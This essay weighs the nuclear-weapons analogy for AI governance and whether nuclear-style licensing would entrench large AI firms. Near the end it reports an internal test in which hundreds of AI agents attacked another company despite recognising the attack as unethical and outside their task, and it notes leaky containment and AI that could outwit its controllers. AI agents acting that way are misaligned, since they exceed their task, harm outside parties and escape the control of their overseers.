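# Is AI like nuclear weapons, and would nuclear-style regulation protect large AI companies from competition?

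## The two disputes and what nuclear regulation consists of

Politicians, AI executives and researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear weapons when arguing for licences, inspections, limits on the sale of computer chips, or a state-run programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Politicians usually make the comparison more bluntly. In September 2026, a diplomat standing for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated in the same way as nuclear weapons and warned that a third world war would also involve AI, according to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian news report.

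Two claims are in dispute. One is that AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough that nuclear history can guide AI policy. The other is that nuclear-style regulation of AI would protect today's largest AI companies from competition.

Settling one of these disputes does not settle the other, though people often argue as if it did. Even if AI is as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, a licence that only five companies can afford still keeps out a sixth. The danger affects whether that loss of competition is justified. If the comparison fails, perhaps for the reason the AI researcher Yann LeCun gives, that bombs exist to destroy while AI amplifies intelligence, governments could still adopt strict rules for AI on other grounds. Those rules could also favour large companies. Afina and Lewis (2023) take roughly this position in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They reject the nuclear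 model outright, but suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines may go on sale. Their suggestion includes staged launches, robust audits and comprehensive risk assessments. Small developers might find these requirements as hard to meet as any in nuclear regulation.

Much also depends on what "guide" means. Hatz's central finding is that much of the literature uses the nuclear record in ways that don't require a close similarity, such as identifying failed policies to avoid or finding terms for thinking about rival powers. Copying a nuclear institution requires a much closer resemblance than learning from its mistakes. Much of the disagreement over the first claim is between people who have different uses in mind.

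### Fission, fuel and bombs

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, the split releases energy and one or more further neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Material that can sustain such a reaction is called fissile, and the two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

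Both materials are hard to get. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but it is difficult and expensive because the two forms have almost identical chemical and physical properties. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, calls enrichment the main barrier to making weapons uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and operators then extract it chemically from the spent fuel. This separation is easier in principle than enrichment, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavily shielded buildings and remote handling.

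The scarcity of this material is the main obstacle for a would-be bomb-maker, more than any secret of design. Inspectors can also count the material. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the world stockpile in 2024 at 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 metric tons of separated plutonium, though it warns that outsiders have limited ability to verify what a country declares.

Engineers design power reactors to release heat steadily for years, and bombs to release as much energy as possible in an instant. A reactor's control rods limit the reaction, and its cooling system carries the heat away. Ordinary reactor fuel is enriched to three to five percent, compared with more than 90 percent for weapons uranium, according to the US Department of Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023).

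Civilian and military uses are harder to separate at the enrichment stage. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can be reconfigured to enrich it for weapons. Some new reactor designs also need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which the US Department of Energy describes as well below weapons grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that independent analysis strongly suggests this uranium could be used in a bomb, in larger quantities. So even in the nuclear field, the proposed model for AI policy, experts disagree about where civilian technology ends and weapons technology begins.

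### Three institutions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants and other civilian users of nuclear material, and enforces its rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise not to hand them over and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

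The IAEA's checks are called safeguards, and its *Safeguards explained* describes them as a yearly cycle. The agency gathers information about a state and compares it with what the state has declared. It then draws up a plan for that state, carries out inspections and other checks, follows up inconsistencies, and publishes a conclusion about whether the state is keeping its commitments. Safeguards are meant to deter cheating, since a state that expects to be caught early has less reason to try. They don't cover protecting nuclear material from theft, which is each state's responsibility.

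The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state bears directly on arguments about competition. To qualify, a state must have exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A booklet from the US Department of Energy lists the five that qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state that joins must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, a duty the treaty does not put on the five. In return, the others get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise about disarmament. These rules apply to states, not companies, but anyone who proposes an NPT for AI should expect the objection that it would favor incumbents.

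### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most of the large companies keep their best weights secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot recall the copies. Hatz notes, drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues on the control of computing hardware, that this way of spreading a dangerous capability has no direct nuclear parallel.

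A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year will probably be unremarkable in two years. Some writers reserve the term for models whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety. It is better to leave danger out of the definition, because whether the most capable models are dangerous is one of the things under dispute.

A common way to regulate only frontier models is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in single arithmetic operations, and large training runs involve so many that legislators write the threshold as a power of ten. Developers can estimate the number before training begins, without testing anything. But it measures the effort put into a model, while regulators care about what the model can do. Nuclear law has similar lines,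 such as the 20 percent enrichment level that separates "low" from "highly" enriched uranium. That line is also a proxy, as the argument over reactor fuel shows, but it at least measures a property of the material itself.

### Four things "nuclear-style" can mean

A call to regulate AI "like nuclear weapons" could mean any of four measures, which would affect the AI industry in very different ways.

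Taken literally, the slogan means a **state monopoly**, because governments own nuclear weapons and companies do not. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses the contrast with AI, where private industry has a much stronger role in deciding what counts as safe. The United States once extended state control well beyond the bomb itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, which it set up in 1946, took over all the plants, laboratories, equipment and staff of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. An essay on OODA Loop, a technology and security site, cites this as a warning against government ownership of AI infrastructure. The nearest AI proposal is a government-led effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, which would be a monopoly only if the government also banned private companies from competing with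 it.

The United States also proposed international regulation of nuclear technology to the United Nations in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, revive the idea of international control for technologies such as AI.

**Licensing before operation** lets private companies run the technology only after a regulator has approved. This measure comes from nuclear power. According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overview* (2016), the NRC regulates only civilian uses, such as power plants, research reactors, fuel facilities and radioactive materials in medicine and industry, so it does not license nuclear weapons. Licence holders also have continuing duties. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an essay in *TIME*, describes a legal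 duty on operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a work included in Hatz's review, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose applying a related principle of nuclear safety to AI, so that a developer would have to show that certain risks are below a set level.

The AI counterpart is the MONITOR Act, a bill by the US senator Adam Schiff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The executive order of June 2026, however, set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, as a Hoover Institution paper points out, expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. A reactor needs its licence before it runs, whereas a model awaiting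 approval under the bill already exists and could be stolen, and its developer may be using it in-house.

**Control of key materials.** The NPT forbids its members to supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. AI has no direct equivalent of fissile material, so the proposals mostly focus on advanced chips, the specialised processors that developers need in great numbers to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues favour chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another proposal in Hatz's review, participating states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside.

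**International inspection.** The best-known proposal is an "IAEA for AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both suggested such an agency. Afina and Lewis object that IAEA inspectors rely on materials that leave measurable traces, even in tiny amounts, and that software leaves none. Supporters of inspection mostly respond by proposing to inspect the chips, so inspection depends heavily on the previous measure.

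These four measures can be adopted together, as they were in the nuclear field, but the charge that regulation would shield large AI companies fits some better than others. A true state monopoly would more likely absorb those companies, or turn them into government contractors, than protect them as independent businesses, though a contractor with no rivals might still do well. International inspection applies first to states, and its effect on companies depends on how each state carries it out. Chip controls could hurt newcomers badly or hardly at all, depending on who may still buy chips. The charge fits licensing best, because licensing determines which companies in a market may operate. But if licenses are required only above a compute threshold, a high enough threshold would exempt every small developer and leave the burden on the largest companies.

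### Capture, entrenchment and justified barriers

"It would protect the big companies" can mean three things. Suppose a government requires a $20 million safety review before any company may release a frontier model.

Perhaps the largest companies lobbied for the review and got the regulator to choose tests that match what the companies already do. That would be regulatory capture, which means steering a rule or a regulator towards the interests of the industry it governs.

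Even a rule that honest officials wrote with only safety in mind can favor large companies if every company must spend the same amount to comply. A $20 million cost is 0.04 percent of one year's sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, but half of the funds of a start-up that has raised $40 million. The result is entrenchment, a lasting advantage for incumbents over entrants.

The remaining possibility is that the review works and keeps out a company whose model would have helped someone carry out an attack, which is the purpose of the rule. Any licence is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or condition that a newcomer must meet before it can compete, but some barriers are worth having. Few people think, for example, that the nuclear power market would improve if operators who cannot run a reactor safely could enter it.

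Large companies may ask for a review out of self-interest, and that same review may both drive out some start-ups that posed no danger and stop a disaster. A rule can therefore be good even if a company lobbied for it, and it can reduce competition even if officials meant well.

The three also call for different evidence. To establish capture, one has to show who asked for what and whether the text changed as a result. Motives are irrelevant to entrenchment, which depends on compliance costs and whether new companies keep arriving. A barrier is justified only if the operators it keeps out are more dangerous than the ones it lets in, and if no cheaper rule would keep them out just as well. Reactor regulators have a fairly settled idea of the accident they are trying to prevent, whereas the literature that Hatz reviews lists ambiguous safety goals among the difficulties peculiar to AI. Until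 regulators can define a safe operator, they will have trouble showing that a licence selects for safety and not simply for size.

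## The case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons

The people who popularised the nuclear comparison mostly wanted to convey how bad the worst outcome of AI could be. Few had a particular licence or safety test in mind. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was reading *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far surpass human intelligence. Musk wrote on Twitter that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was leaning towards some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, but he didn't say what the overseers should do.

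OpenAI made a more specific proposal in May 2023, which Hatz cites as an example of how policy writers adapt nuclear mechanisms. Three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The agency would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Companies and open-source projects below some threshold of capability or computing power would be exempt.

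Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories called for no particular policy, which is probably why competitors could all sign it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for research behind today's AI, signed too. He has also said that releasing the weights of the largest models is like letting people buy nuclear weapons at RadioShack, an American chain of electronics shops. He wants companies to keep the weights to themselves because releasing them lets people skip the expensive training and adapt a finished model to a harmful purpose for very little money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likened selling Nvidia's chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The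 technology writer M.G. Siegler, who cites this remark and others by Altman, thinks it may be time to retire the analogy.

Politicians still make the comparison. In September 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" in an interview, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). His domestic policies are much milder than the comparison suggests, and no government would run a weapons laboratory under them. A law he signed in July requires AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. He rejects a ban on superintelligence because he doesn't think one could work. His international proposals are more ambitious. In *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (2026), he holds up the signing of the NPT as the example to follow and calls for immediate negotiations with allies and adversaries.

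### One history, opposed policies

Like Pritzker, several other people who drew on nuclear history in 2026 want restraint, but they take different lessons from that history. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He lists nine constraints on them, from the supply of electricity to the number of elite engineers, and notes that American regulation is not among them. He compares the present to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba and afterwards began to limit their arsenals and tests. He wants the American and Chinese governments to agree quickly on similar limits through arms control for AI. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looks instead to public pressure, modelled on the freeze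 movement of the 1980s, whose supporters marched to make both superpowers stop building nuclear weapons. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, a comparison with reactors rather than weapons.

Others use the same history to argue for developing AI faster. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* reports growing support for the idea in government and industry. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department posted on X that AI was the next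 Manhattan Project and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. President Trump made the same comparison in the order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that if discovery was the aim, he could have picked the Apollo programme or the Human Genome Project, neither of which built a weapon.

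The Manhattan Project can also serve as a warning that a race can continue after the reason for starting it has faded. According to an essay at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, atomic scientists justified their work by the need to get the bomb before Nazi Germany did, but the work went on after that threat had largely faded.

Supporters of a race and supporters of restraint both think that advanced AI would bring great power and that rivals are pursuing it. They disagree about whether a rival would keep an agreement, and they tend to draw on different decades of nuclear history. Those who favor a race cite the 1940s, when one country got the weapon first, while those who want treaties cite the 1960s, when both superpowers had it and each had reason to fear the other. Nuclear history can't settle whether AI today is closer to 1942 or to 1968.

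Some opponents of restraint would prefer to drop the comparison. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In its view, the real contest is over industrial inputs such as chip factories, computing power and talent, and China is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also finds traditional arms control a poor fit for AI with human-level abilities, but instead of a race it suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

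### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) took a third policy from the Cold War. It proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

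Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works if both sides have weapons that can survive a first strike. Each side then expects devastating retaliation for any large attack, so neither attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) says this expectation has limited great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

The argument for MAIM goes as follows:

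1. A state makes a bid for dominance by starting a project to build superintelligence.
2. Its rivals see two ways this could end. The project succeeds and the state can dominate them, or the state loses control of what it has built. Both outcomes endanger the rivals.
3. The rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project before it finishes. They could use cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strike the data centres.
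4. The first state foresees this. If it expects sabotage to defeat the bid, it has little reason to make one, and the threat may be enough without any attack.

A rival will carry out its threat to sabotage an AI project only if it fears the finished project more than retaliation. It could easily misjudge those risks in a crisis. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* gives conditions for keeping the standoff stable: clear protocols for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities.

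MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, which it can hardly fail to notice, but under MAIM it has to act before the danger arrives, so it has to know how far along a rival is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion in paper filters, and even then some senior US officials refused to believe the result. No similar test will detect the arrival of superintelligence, and people may take a while to agree that it has arrived. A state that can't tell how close a rival is may strike a harmless project or wait too long.

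Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent geopolitical advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone endorses them. The policy consists of measures to make those threats less likely to escalate. That is a reasonable defence of the measures, but it does little to solve the problem that the threshold is hard to see. A government that is unsure how close its rival has come may be more tempted to strike, because waiting could be fatal.

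MAIM is only one part of the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. They also want the United States to become more competitive in AI and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their paper therefore uses the same nuclear history to support deterrence, competition and restraint. In an interview on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilising. He points out that atom bombs have been used in war only when a single country had them.

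### The argument as premises

Underneath these proposals is an argument that people rarely state in full:

1. AI could cause harm on the scale of nuclear weapons.
2. Once a dangerous AI capability has spread, nobody can take it back.
3. Rivalry makes developers and governments less careful than they would otherwise be.
4. Governments have put a technology like this under exceptional control before, with enough success to try it again.

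From these premises, advocates conclude that governments should put AI under exceptional control as well. Each premise needs its own evidence.

**Mass harm.** Advocates of the comparison have to describe how a model could lead to millions of deaths, and show that AI makes this substantially easier than existing tools do. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which criticizes the comparison, lists the dangers that experts mention: biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation, false information, and AI that takes over the internet. Of these, an engineered pandemic could rival a nuclear war, but market manipulation could not. Advocates don't need to show that disaster is likely, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people still amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. But they do need some basis for that probability, and it has to come from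 tests and incidents rather than from the comparison. Nuclear policymakers had the evidence of Hiroshima, whereas *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists the absence of mass deaths so far as one of the ways in which AI differs.

**Irreversible spread** is the best supported of the four, at least for open-weight models. Developers cannot recall downloaded weights, and fine-tuning (cheap further training) can remove a model's safeguards, as Klyman and Piliero note. But irreversibility is a problem only if the model is dangerous and defences can't catch up. Advocates also have to show that keeping a model closed would usefully delay its spread. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, doubts that secrecy would cause much delay. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, key ideas from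 an AI project would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

Irreversible spread is an odd premise for a nuclear comparison, because nobody can download a bomb. Hinton's image works because shops do not sell nuclear weapons, and people can imagine how bad things would be if they did. Irreversible spread may well be a good reason to control AI strictly, but it mostly does not apply to nuclear weapons.

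**Rivalry.** Events in September 2026 offer some evidence on this. On a Saturday morning, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. They also wanted the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal.

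This fits the idea that executives feel unable to slow down alone. It is weak evidence that they would slow down if they could, because it is easy to promise to stop when everyone else stops. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks that a single company has more freedom than this suggests. It could stop its research on new capabilities, define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. Irving also disputes the writer Scott Alexander's view that it is always easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one. He argues that a conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous strategic evidence, which companies seldom do. If a company can pause alone as Irving describes, rivalry explains less of the industry's haste than its leaders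 claim.

Formal models give the premise some support. Stafford and colleagues, in a study that Hatz covers, combine the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race, in which the first to finish takes the prize. They find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If close competition is dangerous, a rule that reduces the number of competitors does some good as well as some harm, and critics who defend competition have to weigh the two.

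**A precedent for control.** In Pritzker's account, which is the usual one, the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both superpowers into negotiating, and the NPT followed. To use this as a precedent for AI, advocates have to show that the treaty and its inspections helped prevent nuclear war, and that the conditions that made them work also hold for AI. Both are hard to show, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop further spread. The Baruch Plan, proposed before the superpowers could destroy each other, failed. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

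In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw on the same eight decades to argue that governing both technologies at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first.

If true, the four premises support strict action of some kind, but they don't establish which nuclear measure to copy or whether any company should still be building frontier models.

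### What researchers use the comparison for

Most scholars who study nuclear history to inform AI policy have a more modest aim than finding a measure to copy. Hatz found her 43 works by searching three academic databases and the web, in English, for nuclear terms together with "artificial intelligence", and then checking reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only proposed extending existing agreements to particular AI applications, such as autonomous weapons.

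These criteria suit her purpose of collecting lessons, but they probably excluded many critics, because someone who thinks the comparison is a mistake has little reason to work through a nuclear case and then make recommendations from it. The review is therefore good evidence of how people who find nuclear history worth studying use it, but not of how many experts think the comparison is sound.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

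- **The early years of a technology.** Several studies look at the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm, because it damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.
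- **International security.** MAIM belongs here, along with work on technology races. Most of these scholars avoid calling the whole AI competition an "arms race", since AI is a general-purpose technology and most of it is not a weapon. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that the more complex the technology, the more trust both sides needed, because explaining it meant exposing sensitive information.
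- **International institutions.** The IAEA is the most popular model here, though most authors who discuss it also stress how badly it would fit software.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This is the newest group and on the whole the most optimistic. Its authors look to nuclear power and aviation for lessons about oversight, incident reporting and insurance. One of them, Trout, examines nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant operator responsible for an accident but caps what it must pay.

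Across these areas, the comparison gives scholars a vocabulary and a set of warnings, both of which are useful even if AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear weapons. Hatz adds a third such use, which is to make ambitious proposals respectable. Putting computer chips under the control of an international body looks less outlandish if serious people once considered doing the same with atomic energy.

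These uses are a good answer to critics who think a list of differences is enough to dismiss the comparison, but they carry different risks. Using the comparison as a warning is fairly safe, because at worst someone avoids a policy that would have worked. Borrowing nuclear vocabulary is riskier, because "arms race" is also a nuclear-era term, and officials who adopt it may behave as if they were in one. Anyone can use the comparison to justify ambitious plans, including the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project. Hatz counts widening the range of options as a benefit, and for researchers it probably is, but a wider range also includes more bad options.

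### Equal magnitude, different structure

The May 2023 statement listed pandemics alongside nuclear war. Both could kill a very large number of people, but governments prepare for them in almost entirely different ways. They use vaccines and disease surveillance against pandemics, and guarded stockpiles and deterrence against nuclear war. Controls have to fit how a disaster would happen, and knowing how bad it could be is not enough to work that out.

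Gibbons, a political scientist, compares the decision to launch nuclear weapons with the decision to release an AI model. An American president can order a launch alone, and the weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could eventually harm millions, but the harm from a release comes later, when some users put the model to malicious use. She quotes two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a broadly useful and improvable capability to the public. A rule that keeps one person from acting rashly addresses a large part of the nuclear danger, but a similar rule for AI wouldn't cover the people who use the model after its release.

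She still finds the comparison helpful for showing how dangerous it is to leave enormous decisions to single individuals, a concern that has led members of Congress to propose limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, raises the same worry. It imagines that a private company called McBombalds built the atomic bomb and that its board then refused to let the government use it on Japanese cities. Readers can agree that the scene is absurd and still disagree about whether the company or the government should make the final decisions about AI.

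*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects that people who equate AI with nuclear war imagine a sudden, total catastrophe. It traces some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race to such all-or-nothing thinking. The essay suggests nuclear winter as a better model, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, temperatures fall, harvests fail, and the damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. It compares this to AI-driven disinformation and polarisation, which are already disrupting societies.

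The strength of this objection depends on the harm in question. Nuclear winter is clearly the better comparison for the slow erosion of public trust. It fits less well for an engineered virus or the loss of control over a superintelligent system, which are closer to what the people who signed the extinction statement feared. The essay also replaces one nuclear comparison with another, which lends some support to Hatz's view that nuclear vocabulary is useful even to people who reject the original analogy.

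The Modern War Institute adds two differences. First, the atomic bomb's effects were immediate and visible to all, while technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread through the economy, and AI may do the same. Second, nuclear weapons have no aims of their own, and neither did the doomsday machines that Cold War planners feared, so nuclear security comes down to controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people in charge of it.

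Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear weapons both pose catastrophic risks, but conclude that governments should look beyond nuclear regulation for ways to govern AI. They favour the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed on how ships should behave near each other and gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. An AI version could require notice of dangerous incidents, or of large training runs before they begin. They also want companies to carry out rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before deploying advanced systems commercially.

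That last proposal is close to licensing, and the structural objection weakens it less than it does most nuclear-style proposals. If the harm comes from what many users do after a model's weights are made public, the release is the last point at which a regulator can deal with a few identifiable people.

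## The reply that weapons destroy while AI amplifies intelligence

The best-known reply to the nuclear comparison comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made it. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) describes the exchange, which took place on a panel at the World AI Cannes Festival in February 2024. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI a year earlier, said that humanity had already decided to handle some technologies with care, such as human cloning. Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, objected that nuclear weapons are one specific application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. LeCun called the analogy "ridiculous", saying that AI makes people smarter while nuclear weapons exist "to wipe out entire cities".

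LeCun wanted to judge AI by whether humanity would be better off with or without it, "not whether the technology is intrinsically dangerous". He and Rossi accepted rules for products but opposed rules for research. LeCun also accused secretive corporations of frightening governments, but their motives don't affect whether the comparison is sound. Brakel answered that disaster was possible, though not certain, and that the possibility was reason enough for oversight.

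A few months later LeCun gave much the same answer to Hinton's comparison of open-weight models to nuclear weapons sold at RadioShack. He said in AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb* that AI is "not a bomb" and "not that dangerous". He said yes when asked whether he would still favour open release once AI was powerful enough to affect humanity.

This reply combines four arguments about what designers intend AI for, how many uses it has, what society loses by restricting it, and whether governments should regulate products and leave research alone. The arguments vary a lot in strength, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

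### Design and use

Unlike a bomb, which is meant to kill people, an AI model is meant to do things like answer questions and write code. That difference doesn't settle whether a technology needs a licence. Power reactors serve a peaceful purpose and still need one, because they can hurt people when something goes wrong.

LeCun's own comparison of AI to jet aircraft has the same problem. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview in TIME, he argued that engineers would make AI safe as they had made airliners safe, through decades of careful refinement. TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers had died as a result of this trial and error. Although airliners have an entirely peaceful purpose, aviation authorities still certify each design before it carries passengers.

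A technology's intended purpose is also an unreliable guide to how people use it. Siegler considers deterrence as a possible positive use of an atom bomb, though he points out that deterring someone with a bomb is the opposite of using it. If deterrence counts as a use, governments have kept almost every nuclear weapon ever built for a purpose that doesn't involve setting it off.

A tool that makes people smarter, as LeCun describes AI, also makes attackers more capable. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes extra safeguards on its most powerful models, which it treats as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. It has also seen coordinated attempts to use its systems for espionage. Tests are needed to measure how much help attackers get in practice, but amplifying intelligence is not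 inherently safe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the nuclear comparison in his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, but he makes a similar concession. He thinks AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and governments start with a monopoly on violence.

The phrase also implies that a person is directing the AI. Agents now carry out long tasks by themselves and can do harm that no user intended. During an internal test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but had joined in anyway.

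LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He says that the agents did exactly what people asked, that OpenAI's containment was leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". His claim about the agents is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account, since nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. He may well be right about the containment, but that doesn't help the case against strict rules. Good engineering can prevent most reactor accidents too, and regulators set standards for it because they don't trust every operator to get it right without them.

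In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous". But he disputes that such failures could end in human extinction.

### One application or many

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) says AI may belong in this group with steam, electricity and computing.

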